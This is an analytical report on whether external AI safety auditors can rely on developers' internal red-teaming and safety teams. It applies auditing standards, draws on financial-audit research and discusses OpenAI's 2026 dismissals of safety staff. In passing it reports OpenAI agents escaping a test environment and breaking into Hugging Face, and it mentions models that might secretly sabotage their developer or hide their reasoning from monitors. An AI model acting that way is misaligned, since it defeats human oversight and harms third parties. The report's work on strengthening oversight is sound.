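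However, loyalty to an employer does not always make people lenient. Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell (2012) found some evidence that internal auditors judged control weaknesses more strictly than external auditors did, and that internal auditors who identified more with their employer were stricter. External auditors who identified more with the client were more lenient. An auditor who dismisses a safety team merely because its members are committed to the company would be going beyond the evidence. Specific incentives, such as stock or a promised promotion, are better grounds for doubt.

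The findings on professional credentials give less support to the IIA's proposal to use its own standards as the yardstick. Alzeban and Sawan (2016) surveyed 229 heads of internal audit at British listed companies and found that adherence to those standards was associated with higher external audit fees. Companies that follow the standards may buy more auditing of every kind, but the result gives no sign that external auditors cut their work in response. In South Korea, Cho (2018) found lower fees and fewer external audit hours where general internal auditors made up a larger share of the internal audit function, but no link between fees and the internal auditors' expertise or experience. Cho concludes that external auditors were unlikely to rely on internal auditors' professional judgment, which is roughly what the standards require internal auditors to exercise.

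In accounting, general staff can take over a lot of routine work, such as counting stock or tracing invoices. At an AI developer, the most valuable internal work is a skilled attacker's search for ways around a safeguard. Both the rules and the habits of auditors discourage reliance on that kind of judgment, which is a problem for AI audits.

### When auditors rely too much

External auditors also respond to pressures that the standards do not mention. In a study she reported in the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 9* (2001), Audrey Gramling gave audit managers a draft time budget and told them it was appropriate unless they were willing to rely on the finished work of the internal auditors, whose competence she described as questionable. Managers whose client wanted a lower fee cut the planned hours by 16 per cent, and those whose client wanted a high-quality audit still cut them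 by 10 per cent.

The managers had not necessarily broken a rule, because ISA 610 rules out "inadequate" competence, which is not quite the same as "questionable" competence. Gramling notes that the cuts do not directly prove that any audit would have been worse. But the client had not asked for the 10 per cent cut, which she suggests competition between audit firms might explain. For some managers, the scenario also included a partner, their superior on the audit, who stressed quality and professional scepticism, but this did not offset the client's pressure on fees.

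AI auditors would probably face fee pressure too. The Illinois bill bans tying payment to the result, but a developer could still choose a cheaper firm the next year. Time pressure could be even stronger when a release is waiting.

Auditors also rely more on internal work when they have helped to plan it. Pike, Chui and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment with 107 experienced auditors, some of whom had, in the scenario, helped to draw up the internal auditors' plan. Those auditors considered the internal function more objective, relied on it more, proposed a smaller budget and repeated less of its work. After all the participants learned of an error that the client's controls should have prevented, the auditors who had helped with the plan still relied more on the internal work than the others did. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first judgment.

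Cooperation of this kind is attractive in AI safety because an outside evaluator who helps plan the developer's red-teaming can steer it towards the claims that matter. But the experiment suggests that the evaluator may come to treat the results partly as its own work, and check them less when a failure should prompt it to check more. The evaluator could reduce this risk by assigning the checking to people who had no part in the planning.

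Auditors can also regain confidence too easily. In an experiment by Farkas and Hirsch (2015), external auditors became less willing to rely on an internal audit function after learning that it had missed a significant weakness. When the company then improved its testing, automated testing fully restored their confidence, while manual testing restored only part of it. Their confidence does not measure whether the new tests would catch the weakness. An auditor could as easily mistake the thousands of attacks that red-teaming software generates for a thorough search.

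Regulators have found similar weaknesses in real audits. In December 2012 the PCAOB reported on its 2010 inspections of eight large firms. In 46 of the 309 audits examined, the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal control. Inspectors chose many of the audits because they looked risky, so the proportion does not describe audits in general. One recurring fault was that auditors did not perform sufficient procedures when they used the work of others. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* notes that a bad inspection hurts an auditor's pay and chances of promotion, which gives auditors a personal reason to resist convenient conclusions. No regulator yet inspects the files of AI auditors in this way.

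### What reliance does to the quality of an audit

Bame-Aldred, Brandon and colleagues (2012), in *A Summary of Research on External Auditor Reliance*, reviewed the literature and found very little research on whether reliance makes auditors miss more errors. They also concluded that researchers knew little about how external auditors evaluate internal audit functions in practice.

The nearest evidence is Ege (2014), which found that companies with better internal audit functions were less likely to have managers who engaged in misconduct, after allowing for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. Companies that were caught had weaker internal audit functions during the years of misconduct and improved them afterwards. This supports having a good internal audit function, but it does not show that an external auditor can safely do less work because a company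 has one.

The gap in the evidence is more serious for AI than for accounting. Accounting errors often come to light later, when a debt goes unpaid or a new auditor examines the opening balances, and the company may have to restate its figures. Auditors also return every year and can compare the internal auditors' past findings with what happened. A safety claim about a rare catastrophe, however, may be false for years without any visible sign, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone could check the claim.

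### Audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Like AI safety, this field lacks settled criteria. These services must assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. An auditor then gives an opinion on compliance, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and the platform must publish the report. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

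The Act also requires each platform to have a compliance function, separate from its operations, whose head reports directly to the management body. Formally, this resembles an internal audit function, but the compliance officers also advise managers on their legal duties and organise and supervise the company's activities relating to the external audit. An auditor who took their assessments as evidence would be relying on people who helped design what the audit examines. By the logic of ISA 610, the auditor would be safer treating much of their work as a control and testing it.

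The European Commission's detailed rules for these audits require auditors to provide reasonable assurance and to consider the risk that their own procedures will miss a failure. These concepts come from financial auditing, but platform audits have no equivalent of accounting rules. An auditor can verify that a platform carried out its risk assessment and still have little basis for saying that its measures were "effective". AI auditors will face the same difficulty with safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

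### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long delegated some of its work to people in industry because it lacks the staff to examine every part of a new design. From 2009, the FAA authorised a unit of Boeing employees to find on its behalf that a design met the rules. The FAA had previously appointed individual engineers who reported to it directly, but Boeing selected the engineers in this unit, and they reported through Boeing's managers.

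The 737 MAX had a software system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. It acted on the reading of a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published the final report of its investigation in September 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. Several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. It also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered said they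 had perceived undue pressure.

The comparison with auditing is imperfect, because the FAA delegated authority to Boeing's employees to make findings in its name, while an auditor who uses internal work still has to reach the conclusion personally. Aviation also had detailed technical rules and decades of accident data, which AI safety lacks. But the FAA's problem in this case did not depend on delegation. Boeing's own test had produced the warning, and the people who knew of it had no effective route, or too little reason, to pass it on. An AI auditor who reads only the reports a developer's managers select could miss a red team's most important result in the same way.

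In December 2020, Congress changed the FAA's system for delegating certification work to manufacturers. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses for this work and appoint safety advisers to communicate with them. The law protects these employees' direct communication with the agency and penalises supervisors who interfere with them. It also restricts the delegation of findings on critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the underlying assumptions about how people will behave. An AI auditor's contract could similarly give it the right to interview red-teamers without their managers present and require it to examine the assumptions behind a test before accepting the result.

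## Which teams at an AI developer could count as an internal audit function

Several teams at an AI developer do work that resembles auditing. Some measure the model's abilities during training, some attack its safeguards, and some review the argument for releasing it. ISA 610's conditions of objectivity, competence and discipline apply to the work of an internal audit function, so an external auditor must determine whether any of these teams is one. If the company has no such function, ISA 610 does not apply, and the auditor must find another basis for using the teams' results.

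### What makes a team an internal audit function

ISA 610's definition of an internal audit function covers consulting as well as assurance, so a team can give advice and still qualify. The IAASB's examples include reviews of non-financial operations and of compliance with laws, so testing safety rather than accounts does not rule a team out.

Under paragraph A2, a team's title does not determine whether it counts as an internal audit function, so a "preparedness" or "stress-testing" team could qualify and a department named Internal Audit could fail to. The main restriction is in paragraph A3, which ordinarily excludes people with operational or managerial duties elsewhere in the company. The IAASB's example is an owner-manager who personally monitors the business. A founder who tries to break the model before launch would ordinarily be excluded for the same reason, even if the testing is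 useful.

The question of whether a team counts as an internal audit function overlaps with the three conditions, because under paragraph 10 the work of a team that fails any of them counts as a control. But an auditor can usually establish a team's duties sooner than its objectivity, so it makes sense to ask first what else the team does and whose work it checks.

Writers on AI often use "internal audit" for any examination a company makes of its own systems. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, reserves the term for a unit that is independent of senior management and tells the board whether the company's risk management works. In his account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that assessment. Even a team that measures a model's abilities carefully is doing the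 chief risk officer's kind of work.

### The three lines model

Companies in finance and many other industries divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model. The first line makes the product and owns its risks. The second line, which often includes the compliance and risk departments, helps the first line manage those risks and monitors and challenges its work. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. External auditors are not part of any of the three lines.

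*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the three lines model to AI developers. It assigns responsibility for the first line to the research leads and product managers who run each project, and above them to the executives in charge of research or products. A safety researcher who works on such a project also belongs to the first line, even if their only job is to make the AI model safer.

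The three lines of defence model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He cites a 2015 survey in which 75 per cent of internal audit professionals who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Critics point out that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the first line or are too close to the people who earn the profits, and that they may not notice that they see only what the first line shows them. An auditor can use the model to sort teams by their duties, but an organisation chart that shows three lines is not evidence that the people in them behave independently.

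### Three routes into the external audit

An external auditor can treat a company's internal work as internal audit work, as a control, or as evidence from the company's own expert. The category determines how much the auditor has to do and what they can use the work to prove.

If a team qualifies as an internal audit function, its work can replace some of the auditor's own tests, provided the auditor evaluates and checks that work as ISA 610 requires. The standard covers direct assistance only from internal auditors, and they may not assist with work that they have reported or will report to management. It therefore does not cover the case where an auditor designs a test and has the developer's safety engineers run it. The auditor would need to supervise those engineers at least as closely as they would supervise internal auditors.

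A control is part of what the auditor examines, under ISA 330, the standard on responding to assessed risks. For a red team, the auditor would check whether its procedure could catch a serious weakness and whether the team followed that procedure throughout the period. The auditor might watch an exercise, follow reported failures through to their repairs, or plant a known weakness in a test copy of a safeguard to see whether the team finds it. A control that works makes an undetected failure less likely, so the auditor can do less direct testing. ISA 330 still requires some direct testing of every material item in the accounts, however good the controls are.

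ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, covers the company's own experts. These are people with expertise outside accounting whose work the company uses to prepare its accounts, such as an actuary who estimates what it will owe its pensioners. The auditor has to assess the expert's competence and objectivity, understand the work, and evaluate whether it is suitable evidence for the figure. A biologist who designs and scores a developer's test of a model's biological knowledge is in a similar position, because the score supports a statement the company makes.

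Almost anyone with relevant knowledge can qualify under the expert route, but it saves the auditor the least work. The result is still the company's evidence for its own claim, and the auditor must challenge the method and assumptions behind it. Few auditors could do that for a biological evaluation without hiring a biologist. Under the guidance in ISA 500, an expert employed by the company also cannot ordinarily be regarded as more objective than its other employees.

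### Where the developer's teams belong

*Evaluators who help to train the model* are the clearest example of a team that does not count as an internal audit function. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it at checkpoints during training, and that pressure to deploy may lead them to play down a worrying result, consciously or not. Colleagues use their scores to decide what to change next, so the evaluations are part of production. An auditor can use those scores only as the work of the company's experts. A company may also have a separate team test the model before release with prompts that the model's developers have not seen. This removes one source of bias, but the team still produces the company's result rather than checking another team's.

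A *safeguards red team* attacks filters and refusal training so that other staff can repair what it breaks. The auditor should treat this work as a control, even if the team built none of the defences, because it is part of making them good enough, as the evening reconciliation is part of keeping a bank's ledger correct. If the developer then cites the team's failure to break a filter as proof that the filter is safe, the exercise also becomes expert evidence, and the auditor has to examine the attacks the team tried.

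A *committee that decides on release* exercises management's authority, so it cannot be part of internal audit. Its approval is a control, and the auditor can test whether the committee met, what results it had seen, and whether it ever refused or delayed a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends next steps to the company's leaders, who may decide without it, so it belongs to the second line. Published rules do not always make such roles clear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was a decision-maker or an adviser. In the policy they examined, the officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions. Someone with that power is a manager for the purposes of ISA 610, even if the post is independent in other ways.

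*Contractors hired for red-teaming* can count as internal audit, depending on who directs them. If the safeguards team chooses the contractors, writes their brief and receives their findings, they are an extension of that team. If the head of internal audit hires them and reports their findings to the board, their work can count as internal audit, because paragraph A2 allows for outsourcing. An auditor should therefore read the contract before giving any weight to the word "independent" in a system card.

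A *true internal audit department* has the status that ISA 610 requires but may have little relevant work to offer. Its staff might have checked whether the safety teams followed the company's framework, which would help with the procedural part of an audit like the one in Illinois. They are much less likely to have tested whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. At most developers, the people who have run the important tests probably lack the required status.

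A *team that stress-tests the developer's own risk report* is the hardest to classify, because it examines other people's conclusions. Anthropic has published such a team's review of its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage, meaning that its models might secretly work against the company. Schuett had earlier suggested that internal auditors with enough technical skill could test models for deception, perhaps as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does. He compared the work but did not claim that the team was an internal audit function.

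### Proposals for internal audit at AI developers

In a 2023 paper, Schuett argued for creating an internal audit function, which, judging by public information, frontier developers did not yet have. He thought that internal auditors could identify evaluations a developer had neglected to run, challenge optimistic readings of results, and sit in on meetings to see whether staff followed the safety framework in substance or only as a formality. He also acknowledged that managers could capture the function, that it would slow the company down, and that its value would depend on whether its members could recognise bad practices.

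*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls, monitoring and incident response), and of governance (who decides and on what information). Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce specialists, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance need few resources and last longer, but can miss a failure in the model or the systems around it. The paper's example is the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but still left open a known vulnerability that attackers used.

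Internal audits can also lag behind model releases. By the paper's figures, major models appear roughly every 110 days, while internal auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year. Rapid reviews take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. An external auditor is therefore more likely to find recent, usable internal audit work on security or release procedures than on the newest model.

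Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. They want the function to be separate from the product and safety teams, with a cooling-off period for anyone who recently helped to design a control. The paper does not specify the length of that period. At an AI developer, a filter often outlives the model it was built for, and its designer would still be judging the same filter a year later. A number of months may therefore be the wrong measure, and a rule tied to the control itself would work better.

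According to Gomez and colleagues, the eighth commitment of the European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign and document responsibility for assessing whether their processes for handling systemic risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models) are adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The Code lets each company decide how to structure the assessment and whether to outsource it, so a developer could give the task to an internal audit department, an outside firm or perhaps a safety team. An external auditor therefore can't assume that a signatory has an internal audit function.

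### Which developers have one

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, including internal audit. All twelve scored low on internal audit.

| Developer | Score for internal audit | What the framework contained |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | Places the framework under the company's independent internal audit |
| G42 | 25% | Promises internal audits of compliance with the policy |
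| Anthropic | 25% | Provides for independent validation and compliance reviews, but names no internal audit function |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Mentions governance reviews without naming who audits |
| xAI | 10% | Promises regular reviews of its own adherence, with no independent audit |
| OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% | No internal audit of AI risk |

The scores are based on documents, and practice may be better or worse. A company that scored zero may still have internal auditors. Schuett's 2022 paper found that the big technology companies all seemed to have an internal audit function, and cited Microsoft's and Alphabet's filings. The low scores show that most such companies had not publicly made AI safety part of their auditors' job. Even for Microsoft, Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks and safeguards or only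 check that staff had followed the procedure. Anthropic replaced its policy while they were finishing the study, so its score appears to be based on the earlier version.

Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, therefore have the best documented cases for having an internal audit function, though both cases more clearly concern compliance with a framework than the truth of a safety claim. The rated versions of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's published frameworks name no internal audit function for AI risk. This may change, because all three signed the White House Accord in September 2026, which commits them to having an internal team that ensures their controls operate as intended. However, a team that ensures controls work may end up running them, which is a second-line duty. An auditor would need to know whether the new teams can only report a broken control or must also fix it.

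### Whether a safety team can qualify

On a strict view, every safety team is a control or a source of expert evidence, and only a separate internal audit department can do work that external auditors may use under ISA 610. This view fits paragraph A3, is easy to apply, and stops a developer from getting a lighter audit by renaming a team. Gomez and colleagues' design also fits this view because it separates internal audit from the safety teams.

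The functional view starts from paragraph A2, which directs the auditor to consider the nature of a team's activities and the team's characteristics. A group that only reviews other people's risk reports, follows written procedures and has a protected reporting line to the board works much like an internal audit team. Excluding it because its members are safety researchers would give weight to a label that doesn't matter under the standard. It could also leave internal audit to people who cannot tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

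The functional view is the better reading of the standard, because A3 excludes people for their conflicting duties, and only "ordinarily". Even on this view, a stress-testing team whose members also design training methods, build safeguards or vote on releases has the duties that A3 describes. The auditor cannot solve this by accepting the team's work on some days and not on others, because ISA 610 evaluates the function as a whole. To qualify, the team would need its own staff and a mandate to examine how the company manages risk, not just an invitation to comment on one report.

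Wrongly treating a team as internal auditors is also a more serious mistake than wrongly treating it as a control. If the team does qualify as internal audit, treating it as a control leads to some unnecessary testing, which is expensive because specialists are scarce, but the opinion remains sound. An auditor who mistakes the developer's own risk staff for internal auditors does less testing while relying on people who helped to make the claim. Until a developer can show that a team has no conflicting duties, the auditor should treat its work as a control or as expert evidence.

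Even if a skilled stress-testing team qualified as an internal audit function, the external auditor could make only limited use of its work. The team mainly judges whether the evidence in a risk report supports the conclusion, and ISA 610 reserves judgments about the sufficiency of tests for the external auditor. The auditor could make more use of any evaluations the team reran to check the report, because someone else can repeat those tests.

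## Whether safety teams are free to report what they find

Under ISA 610, an external auditor judging a safety team's objectivity has to find out whether an honest red-teamer could report a bad result without losing their job or having the result suppressed. The auditor does not have to decide whether the red-teamers are honest. Freedom to report also matters for safety teams that don't count as internal audit, because an auditor must judge the objectivity of a company's experts and of the staff who test its controls.

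In paragraph A7, the IAASB lists the main things to look at: the function's reporting line and access to the board, its other duties, the board's part in decisions about pay and employment, any limits on what the function may tell the external auditor, and any professional rules that bind its members.

### Reporting lines and access to the board

At OpenAI, safety findings formally reach the board through managers. The Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. When OpenAI gave the committee this role in September 2024, it said the committee could delay a release and that company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee can therefore delay a release, but it relies on the people whose decisions it oversees for information.

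Some staff have reached directors by other routes. Korbak, Wang and Balesni state in their open letter of October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Mikita Balesni discussed his safety work with board members and senior executives while he worked at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays a report by the broadcaster NDTV, based on five unnamed sources, that employees had warned management and the board about weak internal security before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An auditor would give such contacts some weight, but they depended on individuals willing to approach a director, and a quieter colleague with a more serious finding might not have tried.

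The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied through 2025 left the decision to proceed with a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Before proceeding, they had to share the decision, the report on the model's capabilities and the internal feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. This is better protection than a briefing because directors would see the report and the staff's criticisms themselves, although the executives would already have decided. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so an auditor would need to check whether the new version keeps this requirement.

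A team's status is also weak if managers can easily abolish it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the company's Preparedness team as the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of the AI safety teams, and mentions a messy reorganisation of the teams that oversee alignment for the most powerful models. Companies reorganise for many reasons, and these changes don't prove that anyone wanted to silence a team. But an auditor who approved a team in spring may find by autumn that it has a new head and reporting line, or no longer exists, and would have to repeat the assessment.

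### Other duties and release deadlines

Paragraph A7 directs the external auditor to check whether internal auditors also have operational duties outside the internal audit function. The open letter describes a safety researcher, Tomek Korbak, who held several roles at OpenAI. He studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, helped write the company's safety strategy, investigated why the newest models had become harder to monitor, and was the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer likewise had both safety duties and a say in releases. Such combinations are hard to avoid because specialists are scarce, and they are not a sign of bad faith. An auditor can partly address the problem person by person, for example by giving little weight to Korbak's view of the strategy he helped write.

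Release deadlines are harder to deal with because they affect everyone on the team at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which twenty US House Democrats questioned the company. They wrote, citing The New York Times, that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI's answer to an earlier letter had not mentioned these warnings.

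This account reached the public third-hand, but an auditor could check it against the company's messages and test schedules. If it is accurate, the executives kept a fast schedule and did not need to change any findings, and the test reports could have been truthful about everything staff had time to observe. An auditor who looks only for altered results would miss this kind of pressure. Comparing the testing staff first planned with the testing they completed would be more likely to reveal it.

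OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. This is good evidence that bad results can change a release decision despite commercial pressure. However, OpenAI cancelled the release after the Hugging Face incident, when another failure would have been especially damaging. A delay made without outside scrutiny would be stronger evidence. The state of California has sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's claim that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". An auditor would need to see the evidence behind that allegation.

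### Pay, shares and the power to dismiss

An internal auditor has more freedom to displease managers if the board controls pay and employment. The OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026 give some indirect evidence of the board's role there. In a letter published on 8 October and addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, the dismissed employees asked the committee to hear their account "from us directly", which suggests that it had not interviewed them before the dismissals. The company's research leaders replied publicly the next day, attributing the decision to an internal investigation, and did not mention a role for the board. At Anthropic or Google, an auditor should ask for employment contracts and board committee charters to see whether the board controls pay and employment.

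Owning shares can threaten safety staff's independence even when nobody pressures them. Developers commonly pay staff partly in equity, so a red-teamer whose finding delays a major release may reduce the value of their own shares. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing, which could make bad news especially damaging before the listing date.

Paragraph A32 of ISA 610 treats a significant financial interest in the company as a possible threat to objectivity, but only for internal auditors who give direct assistance. It exempts pay on terms consistent with those of other employees at a similar level of seniority. This exception is sensible in a company where shares are a small part of an internal auditor's income, but at a frontier AI developer it could excuse almost everyone. A safety researcher might own shares worth many times their salary and still fall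 within the exception, because colleagues at a similar level own as many.

The exception only helps an auditor notice someone with an unusual stake, so it doesn't show that ordinary staff shareholdings at AI developers are harmless. An auditor of a safety claim also needs to know how much the testers would lose if the claim turned out to be false. Paragraph A7 gives grounds for asking, since its definition of objectivity includes freedom from conflicts of interest. The fee study by Chen, Chung and colleagues suggests that financial auditors reason in the same way.

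Equity can also influence what people say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never used them. Former red-teamers may be able to tell an auditor how a test was really run, so the auditor should read exit agreements as well as current staff contracts.

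### What staff may tell an external auditor

The restrictions the IAASB mentions in paragraph A7 include a limit on communicating findings to the external auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI both let staff speak to outside evaluators, with conditions.

Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, and told its own employees to share information with them. It excluded some categories that it considered likely to leak, including model architectures (the internal designs of its models), according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation. A clear exclusion is better than a vague one, because staff know what they may say. But some new designs may let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to monitor. An auditor judging a claim that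 humans can monitor a model would need to know about such a design, and the rule would prevent staff from describing it.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose access includes discussions with the researchers and engineers who did the work. One of the four, Apollo Research, has published the conditions for using what employees tell it, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes. Apollo may not publish information based on these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

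Under this condition, Apollo can still use an employee's remark to decide where to look, and a published refusal to attest would embarrass OpenAI. But to obtain an attestation, Apollo has to put the statement to the company before publication, and if only a few people knew the fact, managers may guess who revealed it. The condition protects OpenAI against an employee's mistake or grudge, but it could also discourage the employee from speaking. An auditor could reduce the risk by finding a document or log that proves the same point and citing only that.

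### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety employees. The case is the best-documented dispute so far about contacts between a developer's safety staff and outside evaluators. OpenAI and the former employees agree on part of the timeline.

Korbak and Balesni both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team and had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI let METR examine the incident, but people inside the company disagreed about the permitted scope. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the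 non-profit Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Balesni had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt, because both wanted developers to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning from human monitors. Balesni told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject, and that he removed company secrets from his proposal before he shared it.

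On 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff summoned the three employees, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

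The accounts differ from this point. Korbak said he was told, verbally and without details, that he was fired because of the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He took this as a hint that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. He also called the dismissals pretextual.

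Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported the mistake within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, but did not say publicly what the problem was. All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article.

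OpenAI has firmly defended the dismissals but given few details. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group. It told the Journal that nobody had approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a basic security practice.

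OpenAI could be right about the misconduct. A company that suspects a leak about its most valuable designs has to investigate, and employment law and decency give it reasons not to publish what it found. Deleted messages are also a problem for auditors, who can't check a conversation that left no record. But OpenAI denies only that it punished anyone for raising concerns, which is narrower than the employees' complaint. In NPR's paraphrase, OpenAI said the mishandling "went beyond" the work with outside evaluators, so that work may still have been part of the case. Korbak and Balesni could then be right that their contacts with evaluators counted against them, even if OpenAI didn't punish them for their opinions.

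Balesni wrote that part of him hoped for a less sinister explanation, a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Earlier cases make outsiders less willing to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Both were accused of leaking, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner says the real reason for his dismissal was that he took a security concern to the board. OpenAI later fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called this "absolutely false", according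 to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI may have had good grounds each time, but an auditor can't tell from outside, and neither can a junior red-teamer deciding whether to speak up.

For this reason, an auditor can draw a conclusion about objectivity without establishing who is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and they asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If staff could not know in advance which contacts were allowed, they had reason to say less to evaluators, whatever OpenAI's motive. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have a stake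 in the dispute, and OpenAI answers that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations. An auditor could test these claims by interviewing current staff in private and asking whether they know the rules.

One of the former employees' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but METR is one of the four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November.

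### Whether conviction can replace structure

Many people who work on safety at AI developers believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, and this belief may protect their judgment better than a reporting line does. A red-teamer who fears for human survival has a strong personal reason not to hide a failure, while a bank's internal auditor may see a misstated loan as a professional matter. Balesni wrote publicly in September, while still at OpenAI, that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. According to the open letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the development of frontier models.

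The strength of these beliefs also gives staff some power. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that objections from employees, journalists and advocates have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort, partly because companies fear losing the people they need. In the experiment by Stefaniak and colleagues, the more committed internal auditors were stricter, which is consistent with this view.

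But even if conviction leads a red-teamer to report a failure, it doesn't determine what happens to the report. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring had enough conviction to speak up, but according to the lawmakers, the executives put the schedule first. A direct line to the board would have let the employees also warn directors, who had the power to delay the tests.

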